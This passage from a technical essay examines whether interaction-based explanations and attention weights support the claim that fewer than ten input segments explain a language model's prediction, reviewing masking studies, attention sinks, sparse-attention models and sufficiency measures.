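So monotonicity holds for most sentences, and the theorem does not cover the rest. The exceptions still have fairly few salient interactions, though clearly more than the other sentences. Ren and colleagues attribute the exceptions to insufficient training. A simpler explanation for some of them could be that the sentence contains words that are evidence against the target, so keeping more of the sentence can lower the score. For gradual decline, Ren and colleagues found values of $p$ between about 0.9 and 1.5, small enough for the theorem to be useful.

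The upper bound is six or seven times the actual count, so the measured interactions are much sparser than the theorem guarantees. Ten words have 1,024 possible AND interactions, and the theorem alone rules out 70% to 80% of them.

It is less clear whether models satisfy the limit on order. Ren and colleagues set $M$ to 9 in this test, which excludes only the one interaction between all ten words. They also show that high-order interactions are usually close to zero in the three models, but later work with the same corresponding author reports many high-order interactions. Zhang and colleagues found that some interactions disappear during fine-tuning and others emerge. Most of these are high-order, and within each group the positive and negative effects largely cancel. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models and found the same cancellation among the interactions that only one model of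 a pair has. These interactions also tend to be of higher order than the shared ones.

This is a problem for the theorem because its bound is weakest when effects cancel. The two papers measure cancellation over all orders together, so their results don't give $\eta$ for any single order, but they suggest that we can't assume $\eta$ is large.

Both papers interpret the cancelling interactions as noise that the model has learned, but these interactions could also come partly from the method. High-order interactions amplify any irregularity in the scores, and masking ten words of a short prompt creates many odd inputs on which the scores may be irregular. The cancelling interactions rarely appear in a second model, which fits both explanations, since two models may well respond differently to the same odd input.

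Some tasks produce very large interactions even without noise. One exception that Ren and colleagues list is deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Suppose a perfect model gives a score of 1 for an odd number and −1 for an even one, and the analyst masks the ones in the string "111". Each single digit then has an AND effect of 2, each pair −4, and all three together 8. Added to the score of −1 when all three are masked, these effects give the correct score (−1 + 6 − 12 + 8 = 1), but they are much larger than the scores they explain. With ten ones, the largest effect has a size of 1,024. Few prompts are this extreme, but counting and checking tasks have a somewhat similar structure, so results on ordinary sentences may not apply to them.

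Ren and colleagues proved the theorem only for AND interactions. Chen and colleagues and Qin and colleagues extend it to OR interactions, arguing that these are AND interactions with the masked and unmasked states swapped. However, *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), from the same research group, notes that sparsity "has not been proven" when both types are used together.

The more careful view is correct, and sparsity is an empirical finding for the combined method. The conditions must also hold when the two states are swapped. Gradual decline then requires that masking just one or two segments already removes a fair share of the score. In the movie example, masking one adjective doesn't lower the score, so the condition fails for every value of $p$. OR interactions are meant for exactly this kind of case. The conditions would also have to hold separately for the two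 parts into which the optimiser splits the score, and those parts weren't chosen to meet them. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* relies on experiments, and finds about 22 salient interactions per image in a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

### How many interactions are salient

Zhang and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues for the claim that a prompt usually has 50 to 150 salient interactions, but the averages Ren and colleagues report are mostly lower. Counting OR interactions as well may explain part of the difference. For OPT-1.3B, the mean was 29 and the standard deviation was 52, so a minority of sentences must have far more salient interactions than the rest.

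All these counts depend on a threshold set as a fraction of the strongest effect. In the prompt about Newton's laws, the strongest effect was 5.99, so a 5% threshold is 0.30, which corresponds to a 35% change in the odds. In a prompt whose strongest effect is 1, the 5% threshold is 0.05, which corresponds to a 5% change in the odds. A single dominant word can therefore make a prediction look simple by raising the threshold for every other effect.

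Qin and colleagues use a stricter threshold of about 10%. When they varied it between 5% and 20%, their ranking of 50 models by sensitivity to prompt wording hardly changed. This supports their comparison between models, but the number of salient interactions can still change a lot, since raising the threshold can only remove interactions.

The interactions below the threshold can also matter in total. If 1,900 of them had an average effect of 0.01, they would add 19 to the score of the full prompt, more than enough for almost any prediction. In practice they have mixed signs, and Ren and colleagues found that their strength falls off roughly exponentially, so the total is probably much smaller. But a count of salient interactions is of little use without the error from dropping the others.

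Interactions can be sparse even when many words matter. Ten words have up to 2,048 AND and OR effects, so 50 to 150 salient interactions are 2% to 7% of the possible ones, but five to fifteen times the number of words. Six words have at most 126 AND and OR interactions, so 150 salient ones must involve at least seven of the ten words.

The counts also exclude interactions with words outside the candidate set, which stay visible in every masked state. If the analyst chooses "green" as a candidate but leaves "hand" in the fixed background, masking "green" lowers the score from 3 to −1.8. The explanation then assigns "green" an individual effect of 4.8 and has no joint effect to report. The prediction "beginner" still depends on both words, but the explanation lists only "green".

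## The evidence that fewer than ten segments are enough

An explanation attributes none of the prediction to words outside the candidate set, so any evidence for "fewer than ten" depends on how researchers choose the candidates. Zhang and colleagues write that "extensive experiments on large language models" support their remark, but don't name any. The natural places to look are their own experiments and three other studies that use the same kind of interactions. In all four, the researchers choose the candidate words before computing the interactions.

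### How researchers choose the candidates

Lou and colleagues take sentences from financial texts and Wikipedia, cut each one off partway and explain the model's prediction of the next token. If more than ten words remain, the researchers set aside those with little meaning, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, and draw ten of the others at random. The words not drawn stay visible in every masked state.

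A random draw can easily miss the words that matter. If a prediction depends on three particular words and the prompt has 12 eligible words, a random draw of ten includes all three 55% of the time. With 30 eligible words, this falls to 3%. Excluding small words can also leave out important ones, because the preposition "without" and the conjunction "unless" can each reverse a sentence's meaning.

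Zhang and colleagues also sample words from each prompt, but they don't say how many. One of their worked examples is a 19-word prompt in which the New York Department of Health recommends masks "in all public", with "settings" as the target. The interactions they list for Qwen2.5-7B involve ten phrases, including "New York", "wear", "KF94 masks" and "public". These phrases cover 13 of the 19 words and leave only "of", "that", "should", "or", "in" and "all" in the background. The example is therefore close to an analysis of the whole sentence, and it needs at least ten segments unless the weaker interactions are ignored.

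In their main experiments, Qin and colleagues treat every word outside the template as a candidate instead of sampling. This is the most complete of the four designs and the only one that could find more than ten important words, since the question about egg-laying animals has 13 candidates. But the number of masked states limits the design to fairly short questions.

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) examines how models reach legal verdicts. Two lawyers with more than ten years of experience chose ten informative phrases from each case. A group of 16 experts and volunteers then labelled each phrase as relevant to the verdict, irrelevant, or forbidden (for example because it describes somebody else's crime). Lawyers are good at choosing the phrases that should matter, but a model may rely on others, just as the name "Drake" mattered in the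 riddle about the three children, though few people would have picked it.

| Study | Candidates | Models | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sampled words, number not stated | 5 models, 3B to 8B | Reddit comments, legal questions, general instructions; 20 prompts per setting in the sparsity check |
| Lou and colleagues | 10 random content words | 16 models, up to about 14B | Financial texts and Wikipedia; 20 prompts from each |
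| Qin and colleagues | All question and option words | 50 models, 0.5B to 72B | Two multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC and MMLU), plus open-ended tasks |
| *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* | 10 phrases chosen by lawyers | 4 models, 7B to 14B | Five legal datasets; 100 cases per task |

All of these models are openly available, and three of the four studies test no model larger than about 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues are therefore extrapolating when they say that the small number of segments makes their method practical for "large-scale models". The studies are also not independent replications, because three come from Quanshi Zhang's group, and Wen Shen, the corresponding author of the fourth, co-wrote the paper on the sparsity theorem with him.

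### The number of segments never varies

A study that analyses ten words can show that some of them don't matter, but not that more than ten do. Even to show that some don't matter, it would have to report how many words have a salient effect, not just how many interactions do.

An analyst could test the claim by ranking the words of a prompt by importance, masking the top five, then the top ten, then the top fifteen, and measuring how much of the score the remaining words still produce. If masking more than the top eight hardly lowers the score further, eight are probably enough, at least for that prompt and that ranking. Even computing all interactions among fifteen words takes only 32,768 model runs per prompt, which is feasible for a few hundred prompts.

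Zhang and colleagues vary the model, the dataset and the number of training steps, but they report no experiment that varies the number of words. Right after the remark about ten segments, they move on to implementation details.

They test how well the interactions match the model's scores only on masked versions of words they have already chosen, and the match would be just as exact for ten irrelevant words.

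### What the fixed background hides

In an invented example, an analyst chooses ten candidate words from a 40-word prompt. The score is 5 for the full prompt, 3 with only the ten candidates masked, and −3 with all 40 words masked.

The prompt as a whole therefore raises the score by 8 points, but masking the ten candidates removes only 2 of them. If $B$ is the background and $N$ the whole prompt, the share that depends on the candidates is

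$$\frac{v(N) - v(B)}{v(N) - v(\emptyset)} = \frac{5-3}{5-(-3)} = 25\%.$$

The analyst can still compute interactions among the ten words that match all 1,024 masked states exactly. The surrogate starts from a constant, the score with all ten words masked, which is 3 here. This constant already includes the 6 points from the background, so the surrogate doesn't have to explain them.

Zhang and colleagues divide their errors by the gap between the full prompt and the prompt with the candidates masked, which is only 2 points here. An error of 1% is then just 0.02 points, even though no interaction accounts for the other 6 points. A different ten words might account for 6 of the 8 points, but their interactions would match their own 1,024 states no better, so the test can't distinguish a good choice of words from a bad one.

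This share is an illustrative check, not an established metric, and a low value doesn't prove that the ten words are insufficient. If the analyst masks the background, keeps only the ten words and gets a score of 4, those words are nearly enough by themselves, and masking them did little because the background repeats the same information. If the score is −2, they are almost useless without the background. Both cases are compatible with the same 1,024 measurements, because all of them include the background. Two more runs, one with only the ten words visible and one with everything masked, would distinguish the two cases.

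The background also changes the interactions themselves. Suppose one could compute AND interactions $I$ among all 40 words. The effect that the analyst reports for a set $S$ of candidates, with the background visible, would then be

$$I_B(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq B} I(S \cup L).$$

The formula follows from universal matching. The score of any masked state that keeps the candidates in $T$ and the whole background $B$ is the sum of the effects of all subsets of $T \cup B$, including the empty set. Each subset combines some candidates $S$ with some background words $L$, and grouping the subsets by $S$ gives the formula. With 30 background words, every reported effect is the sum of about a billion interactions. In the smallest example, with only "hand" in the background, the reported effect of "green" is 4.8, which is the sum of 0.5 for "green" alone and 4.3 for the pair.

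So an interaction that appears to involve one or two words may involve many, because its order counts only candidates, not background words. If the effect of a phrase depends on five background words, the analysis still reports an interaction of order one. This weakens one of the conclusions of *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*. The study finds mostly low-order interactions and infers that the models guess verdicts from a few local phrases, contrary to the belief that they can carry out long chains of reasoning.

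In one of the study's cases, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, and Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel, which kills him. The model SaulLM-7B correctly names Andy's offence as "Assault". The phrase "with a shovel" has an effect of 0.93 on this answer, even though Bob used the shovel, while "bit" has an effect of 0.33 and "slightly injured" 0.47. The study concludes that the model tends to memorise which verdicts go with words such as weapon names, instead of working out who did what.

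That may well be right, but none of the ten phrases is a name. "Bob" is visible in all 1,024 masked states, so the analysis can't measure a joint effect of "Bob" and "with a shovel" to check whether the model connects the two. The effect of 0.93 shows that the shovel raises the score for Andy's offence when the names are visible, but it doesn't show how the model uses the names.

A second case suggests that a segment with a small individual effect can decide an answer. Two men rob Andy, who is a judge, and SaulLM-7B answers "Robbery". The phrase "a judge" has an individual effect of only 0.19, which raises the odds by about a fifth, but when the researchers replaced it with "a volunteer", the answer changed to "Not mentioned". Replacing a phrase differs from masking it, and the occupation also has joint effects with other phrases. Still, an analyst who keeps only the segments with the largest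 individual effects could easily drop this one. If the lawyers had left the phrase in the background, nobody would have noticed its effect.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing sufficiency when they ask whether the interactions that survive fine-tuning are enough for "basic inference". They convert the summed effects of these interactions into a probability and compare it with the correct answer on test examples. The surviving interactions match the correct answer better than the ones that fine-tuning removes. But their formula, as printed, leaves out the constant. In the 40-word example, the interactions sum to 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, while the model's score is 5, which gives 0.993. The test can reasonably compare groups of interactions with each other, but it can't establish that the chosen words are enough to explain the prediction.

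### When a sample of words is enough

Much of this matters less for Zhang and colleagues, who only need a stable distribution of interactions, averaged over many prompts. They use the same method to measure a model before and after training, so a bias that affects both measurements in the same way largely cancels out. A random sample of words can even work better here than a careful selection, because the most important words in a prompt may have an unusual mix of interactions.

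However, the distribution depends on the number of candidates. Adding "hand" to the candidates turns part of a first-order effect of "green" into a second-order effect of the pair. More candidates generally move interactions to higher orders, so the statement "most interactions are of low order" may be true with six candidates but false with twelve. A comparison of two training stages should be less sensitive to the number of candidates, which would be easy to check by repeating the analysis on the same prompts with, say, eight and twelve words.

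Qin and colleagues provide some evidence that selecting words does not harm comparisons between models. In their analysis of open-ended tasks, they merged words into phrases and left uninformative words in the background. Models were still less sensitive to the wording of a prompt if they were larger, had been fine-tuned, or used all their parameters for every token, or if the prompt contained worked examples.

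But leaving out 20 words could hide half of the relevant effects in every model without changing how the models rank. An explanation of why a model gave a particular answer would then miss half of those effects.

### Stability when the template changes

If a handful of words really captures how a model reaches a prediction, the explanation should survive changes that don't matter. Qin and colleagues compared five nearly identical templates and found that most of the salient interactions changed considerably even when the model's answer stayed the same. When the answer changed too, about half of these interactions changed sign, 43% to 47% kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half, and only 3% to 7% stayed similar.

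To compare models, Qin and colleagues divide the difference between an interaction's effects under the two templates by the average size of those effects. The result is 0 if the effects are identical and 2 if they have opposite signs. The average result for interactions that are salient under at least one template ranges from 1.27 for the most stable of the 50 models (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) to 1.75 for the least stable (Mistral-7B-v0.3). For two effects of the same sign, 1.27 means that one is about 4.5 times as large as the other.

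Part of this instability comes from the way it is measured. Every salient interaction counts equally, so a weak one that falls from 0.12 to 0.05 adds more to the measured instability than a strong one that falls from 1.0 to 0.5. An interaction also enters the average if it passes the threshold under just one template, which favours interactions that happened to be large once. Because the effects under each template are scaled by the strongest one, a change in a single dominant interaction changes the scaled values of all the others. Interactions among few words were generally more stable than those among many. In the question about egg-laying animals, for example, the pair "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the four-word interaction that includes "NOT" and "dogs" fell sharply.

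The interactions between words can change from one template to another while the same words stay important. In an invented example with four words, the first and second have a joint effect of 2 under one template, and so do the third and fourth. Under another template, the first and third have a joint effect of 2, and so do the second and fourth. The interacting pairs are all different, but each word still has a Shapley value of 1 and the total effect is still 4. A list of important words can therefore be much more stable than a list of interactions, which is a point in favour of counting segments.

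The experiment is harder to reconcile with leaving the template out of the explanation. When changing the template turns a right answer into a wrong one, the interactions among the question words change, so the analysis detects an effect. But the candidate set contains only question words, so the explanation cannot include the cause, which is entirely in the template.

### Stability across models

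Lou and colleagues compared interactions between pairs of models given the same prompt, the same ten candidates and the same target token. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. Depending on the pair, they found 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 that only one model had.

At both ends of these ranges, the counts add up to 80 (2 and 78, 22 and 58), as they would if the researchers kept each model's 80 strongest interactions. In that case, the total is another setting the researchers chose, not a finding. Two random selections of 80 from the 2,046 possible AND and OR interactions among ten words would have about three in common, and about half of these would have the same sign. Two shared interactions are therefore no better than chance, while 22 are far above it. The true chance level is probably somewhat higher, because salient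 interactions aren't spread evenly over all orders.

Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ, so a low overlap doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. But when the overlap is low, we can learn little about one model from a list of the other's interactions, even if both predict the same word.

The shared interactions are few but carry much of the effect. Lou and colleagues add up the shared effects and the non-shared effects separately and compute

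$$\kappa = \frac{|v_{\text{shared}}|}{|v_{\text{shared}}| + |v_{\text{non-shared}}|},$$

averaged over prompts. Between the more advanced models in their sample, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, $\kappa$ was 61% to 77% on the financial texts. They describe this as more than two thirds of the prediction score, which is a little generous at the lower end.

This is probably the best evidence in these studies that a short explanation can capture much of a prediction, since at most 22 interactions account for well over half of the net effect. But $\kappa$ makes the shared interactions look more important than they are, because the non-shared ones largely cancel before the comparison, so non-shared effects of 10 and −9 would count as 1. Cancelling effects also matter for faithfulness, because masking a word can remove the positive effect and leave the negative one.

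The constant is also missing from $\kappa$. If shared interactions accounted for 70% of the effects in the 40-word example, they would explain 1.4 of the 2 points that depend on the candidates, which is only 17.5% of the 8 points that the whole prompt contributes.

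## Whether attention weights show that few tokens matter

Zhang and colleagues write that language models "attend" to only a few segments, but their evidence comes from masking words and measuring the change in the score. Strictly, attention is the averaging step that an analyst interferes with when she blocks a token. Anyone with an open model can read the weights in this average from a single run. If nearly all the weight fell on fewer than ten tokens, this would be additional evidence for the claim.

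### Where the weights come from

The formula for blocking attention took the relevance $a_{tj}$ of position $j$ for position $t$ as given. To compute it, the model derives three vectors for each position from its current internal state: a query, a key and a value. The relevance depends on how well the query of $t$ matches the key of $j$:

$$a_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key. A function called softmax then divides each $e^{a_{tj}}$ by the sum of these terms over all positions up to $t$, which gives the weights for averaging the value vectors.

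In the prompt about Anna, suppose the last position has the query (3, 1, 0, 2) and "Lisbon" has the key (2, 2, 1, 1). Their product is 6 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 10, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives a relevance of 5. If the only other words were "nurse", "bakery" and "a", with relevances of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 93.0%, 4.6%, 1.7% and 0.6%. Each point of relevance multiplies a word's weight relative to the others by about 2.7, so a moderate lead in relevance becomes a very large lead in weight.

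"Lisbon" would get a smaller share of the weight in a long prompt. Next to a thousand words with a relevance of 0, it would get only 13%, and it would need a relevance of about 9.1 to get 90%. No weight is exactly zero, so counting the tokens a model attends to requires a threshold, just as counting salient interactions does.

Each layer also runs this step many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads in total, so every position has 1,024 sets of weights.

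### How concentrated the weights are

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines what happens to a model when some of its parameters are deleted. Before any deletion, the attention of an average head had an effective support of 11.4 tokens, meaning it was about as concentrated as attention spread evenly over that many tokens. But 42% of the attention weight went to the first token of the text, and an average can hide very large differences between heads.

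Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, found such differences even within single heads. They studied retrieval heads, the minority of heads that pick out related content from far back in the text. When the task was to find one fact hidden in a long document, two tokens held 96.6% of a head's attention weight. When the current token was "Galápagos" in a long passage, about 8,000 tokens together held 90%. In another measurement, on a context of 35,483 tokens, the top 2,048 tokens held 64% of the weight and the top 16,384 held 94%.

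*SemShareKV* (2025) averaged the attention weights over the heads of each layer and found in three models that fewer tokens cover a given share of the weight in deeper layers. *Tactic* (2025) also reports less concentration in earlier layers, and adds that the number of tokens attended to can differ sharply between neighbouring words. In an output beginning "The Answer is", for example, "Answer" attends to far fewer tokens than "is".

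Attention often concentrates on tokens that nobody would list in an explanation. *LayerCake* (2025) reports that punctuation gets the most attention in the first five layers of LLaMA 2-7B, and that attention shifts towards content words only after that. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) classified 80 highly ranked heads of Pythia 410M, a small open model, and found that 25 attend mainly to the previous token, 18 to the current token and 20 to the first token. Such heads can be extremely concentrated, but they select tokens by position, so their concentration is little evidence of which words in the prompt are relevant.

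### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its content. It is usually the first token, often just a marker for the start of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the sink receives 20% to 50% of the attention in some cases. The paper attributes this to the softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant.

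The first token is a convenient attention sink because every later position can attend to it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that placing weight there keeps the model from mixing information between positions too much. If a model was always trained with a start marker, removing the marker removes the sink. A model trained without one forms a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first.

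*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that, in the layers of Mistral-7B it tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm than switching the head off. The paper concludes that the sink weight is "not a read". The weight seems mainly to keep a head from adding irrelevant content.

There is some disagreement about what attention sinks encode. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that sinks encode global information. In an ordinary text model, a sink at the first token can't encode information about the rest of the prompt, because attention never updates the first token with information from later tokens (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). If every prompt starts with the same marker, the marker's internal state is the same in every prompt.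 A sink later in the text could carry information about the tokens before it.

Sinks make attention look more selective than it is. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token, which is the sink, 10% on nine other tokens and 10% on the rest of a long prompt. Ten tokens hold 90% of the weight, but the nine that carry content hold only half of the weight outside the sink.

Developers can also change the size of the sink. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes earlier work by Qiu and colleagues in which adjustable gates cut the first token's share of attention from 47% to under 5%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so a head's weights can sum to nearly zero. Because attention concentration depends this much on the architecture, it is a poor basis for a general number like ten.

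*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head writes from that position. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 then counts for 0.06, while a weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 4 counts for 0.2. This corrects for attention sinks with small vectors, but it doesn't measure the effect on the prediction.

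### How many tokens sparse-attention models keep

Removing the tokens with low attention weights and checking whether the model still works is better evidence of whether few tokens matter than the weights alone. Sparse-attention models always run with some tokens removed, because each position can attend to only some of the earlier ones.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company DeepSeek describes a model that attends to only some of the earlier tokens. In each layer, a small scoring network called an indexer ranks all earlier tokens for the current position, and attention uses only the top 2,048, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token context. DeepSeek compared an experimental version with the preceding model, which attends to all earlier tokens, and found no substantial loss in performance on tasks with short or long contexts. On one independent test of long-context reasoning, the sparse model scored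 four points higher. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 as other models that use this mechanism.

DeepSeek's later models merge neighbouring tokens into compressed entries before selecting among those entries, and they always keep the 128 most recent tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the newest of these models.

| Model | Entries selected per position | Tokens per entry |
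|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 2,048 | 1 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash version | 512 | 4 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro version | 1,024 | 4 |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 512 | 2 in the first half of the network, 1 in the second |

Even the smallest of these selections is about fifty times as large as ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also selects entries this way in only 21 layers. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that another 20 layers attend to the whole context in a coarser form, with 128 tokens per entry.

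These numbers don't refute the claim about ten segments. Engineers chose them as budgets that would work for all kinds of text, so a given prediction may need far fewer tokens. The budgets are also in tokens, not segments, and ten sentences can easily contain 200 tokens. They don't test the claim for short prompts, because DeepSeek-V3.2 would keep every token of a prompt with fewer than 2,048 tokens, such as a sentence or multiple-choice question like those in the masking studies.

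DeepSeek also trained its model on more than 900 billion tokens with the restriction in place. The good results therefore show that a model can learn to work with 2,048 tokens per step, not that the original model used so few. These benchmarks also measure whether answers are correct. Two models can give the same answer with quite different log-odds, so preserving accuracy is a weaker requirement than faithfully matching the score.

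Zhou and colleagues worked with models that had been trained to read the whole text. One method they tested, RazorAttention, needs no retraining and drops distant tokens from memory for all but 15% of the attention heads. The average score on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, fell only from 53.8 to 53.0. But the score on Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, fell from 38.3 to 29.2. The average can therefore hide a serious loss on predictions that depend on many parts of the text.

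They also tried giving the retrieval heads a fixed budget of 4,096 tokens per position, but this did poorly on a test with 64,000-token contexts. Their method instead keeps adding tokens until it covers an estimated 90% of the attention weight. With about 600 steps of further training, it preserved almost all of the accuracy.

### From one head to the whole model

*Twilight* (2025) bounds the error from dropping tokens with little attention weight. If the remaining tokens hold a share $p$ of a head's weight, the error in the head's output is at most $(1-p)\,\lVert V \rVert$, where $\lVert V \rVert$ measures the size of the value vectors. With $p = 0.9$, the error is at most a tenth of that size. This bound applies to one head at one position, but the prediction depends on all heads in all layers.

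If each of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads attended to only ten tokens, together they could cover up to 10,240 different ones. The real number is probably much lower, because heads overlap. *ProxyAttn* (2025) compared the 1,024 tokens with the most weight in different heads and found that, in long texts, many heads focus on largely the same tokens and differ mainly in how concentrated their attention is. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reuses each selection of tokens across a group of four or six consecutive layers. It makes only eight selections per generated token and still outperforms its predecessor overall. This overlap makes a small set of important tokens more plausible, but a shared set of a thousand tokens would still be much larger than a set of ten.

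Information can also reach the last position indirectly, because later positions carry information from earlier ones. In the Anna prompt, the last position could put all its attention weight on "country" and still depend on "Lisbon", "abroad" and "moved". If every position attended to ten others in each layer, information from up to a thousand positions could reach the last one within three layers.

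Such indirect effects seem to be mostly weak in one part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's attention, which reads only the last 128 tokens. Each of the 20 layers in the second half of the network builds on the layer below, so reconstructing this part exactly requires the last 2,560 tokens. DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 and reports a negligible effect on answer quality, although the model can still access older text through its selected entries.

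In conversations, information can reach a prediction indirectly, through text the model wrote earlier. In an example from Tang and colleagues, an airline assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The turn with the most attention is a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The statement is based on the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance record, which the assistant had combined in an earlier turn. On one set of such conversations, tracing sources from the attention weights once found 18% of the original sources. Repeating the procedure for each intermediate turn raised this to 87%. Language models produced the reference answers, so the test measures agreement with annotations of where the information came from, not with the causes inside the model.

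Masking the insurance record might not reveal this dependence either, because the assistant's earlier turn already contains the conclusion drawn from it.

A model can attend to different parts of the prompt for each token it generates, so a whole answer can depend on far more of the prompt than any one token in the answer does.

Conversely, diffuse attention doesn't show that many tokens are necessary. A head may spread its weight evenly over a thousand tokens that carry much the same information, in which case removing most of them would change little.

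### Whether attention agrees with masking

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied text classifiers, mostly recurrent networks with a single attention layer. They found that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of importance, including leave-one-out, and that very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding alternative weights doesn't show that the original ones are meaningless, since a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Their dispute has limited bearing on a model with a thousand interacting heads, where it isn't obvious which weights to use.

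In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested the attention weights of the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They randomly blanked out word embeddings, with probabilities based on each attribution method's scores, and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. Methods that give higher scores overall would keep more words, so they rescaled the scores to make every method keep the same share of words on average.

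Keeping the words with high attention preserved the prediction somewhat better than keeping random words. Averaged over five datasets, attention scored 0.49 in one model and 0.46 in the other on sufficiency, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores. But removing the high-attention words did about as much damage as removing random words. On comprehensiveness, the averages were 0.77 and 0.51 for attention and 0.78 and 0.50 for random scores. On short movie-review sentences, removing high-attention words did less damage than removing random words in both models.

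Value Zeroing, which blanks out token representations and measures the effect directly, did about as badly as attention, with nearly the same averages on both tests. Redundancy, as in the "boring and disappointing" sentence, may be part of the reason. In the conversations Tang and colleagues studied, replacing attention with a masking method in the repeated procedure didn't improve the results either. The overlap with the annotated links between turns, on a scale up to 100, was 65 to 67 with masking and 66 to 73 with attention.

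The methods Huang and Chan tested beat random scores only when they kept more than about half of the words, which casts more doubt on whether ten words are enough. Huang and Chan leave open whether the methods rank the most important words badly or the tasks need more context. If the tasks need more context, ten words would be too few for most of the longer reviews in their data.

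## Testing whether a set of segments is sufficient

The most direct way to test whether a few segments are enough is to keep them, mask everything else and measure how much of the score remains. Suppose a prompt contains a hotel review of 12 sentences, followed by the question of whether the guest would stay there again. The sentences are the candidate segments and the question is the fixed background. The model answers "No" with a score of 4, which falls to −1 when the analyst masks the whole review, so the review contributes 5 points. (These numbers are invented.)

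The strongest sentence is about bedbugs. If the analyst keeps only this sentence, the score is 1.5, so half of the review's 5-point contribution remains. If she also keeps the sentences about the broken shower and the rude manager, the score is 3.5 and 90% remains. But if she masks these three sentences and keeps the other nine, the score is still 2.5. Only 30% of the contribution is lost, because the guest also complains about the noise and the bill.

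With $N$ as the set of all candidates and $S$ as the chosen segments, the two measures are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{v(S)-v(\emptyset)}{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{v(N)-v(N\setminus S)}{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}.$$

The three sentences have a sufficiency of 90% and a comprehensiveness of 30%, so they are enough to produce most of the score but aren't necessary for it.

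The two measures differ because segments interact. Keeping $S$ preserves the AND effects entirely within $S$ and every OR effect with at least one member in $S$. Masking $S$ removes every AND effect with a member in $S$, but only the OR effects entirely within it. The score preserved by keeping $S$ minus the score lost by masking it therefore equals the OR effects shared between $S$ and the other segments, minus the AND effects shared between them. In the hotel review this is 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 points, so redundancy outweighs joint dependence.

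Idioms have the opposite pattern. In the earlier "green hand" example, "green" is almost necessary but far from sufficient, since masking only that word removes 96% of the contribution, while keeping only that word preserves 10% of it.

Zhang and colleagues' claim that fewer than ten segments are often sufficient holds only if those segments score high on the first measure. The second measure is needed to find out what would change the model's answer.

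### How the tolerance changes the number

The analyst can rank the sentences, add them one at a time and record the score after each step. This gives a curve of retained score against the number of segments kept. For the hotel review, with most of the scores taken from the earlier invented example of ten candidate words, it might look like this:

| Sentences kept | Score | Share of the 5 points | Probability of "No" | Closeness of the output distribution |
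|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0% | 0.27 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.82 | 65% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 76% | 0.94 | 88% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 90% | 0.97 | 96% |
| 6 | 3.95 | 99% | 0.98 | over 99% |
| 12 | 4.0 | 100% | 0.98 | 100% |

The last column uses the Hellinger distance, which Huang and Chan use to compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}.$$

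The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Each percentage is the share of the distance between the fully masked prompt and the full prompt that the kept sentences close, assuming the model answers only "Yes" or "No".

One sentence is enough for the model to give the same answer, but reaching 99% of the score takes six sentences. Matching the whole distribution is easy here because only two answers are possible. When many next words are plausible, the same few segments may preserve the most likely word but still change the probabilities of all the others.

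The test can be trivial if it requires only the same answer. If the model answered "No" with the whole review masked, zero sentences would be sufficient. The curve can also rise above 100%. If one sentence praises the view, masking it makes "No" more likely than it is with the full review.

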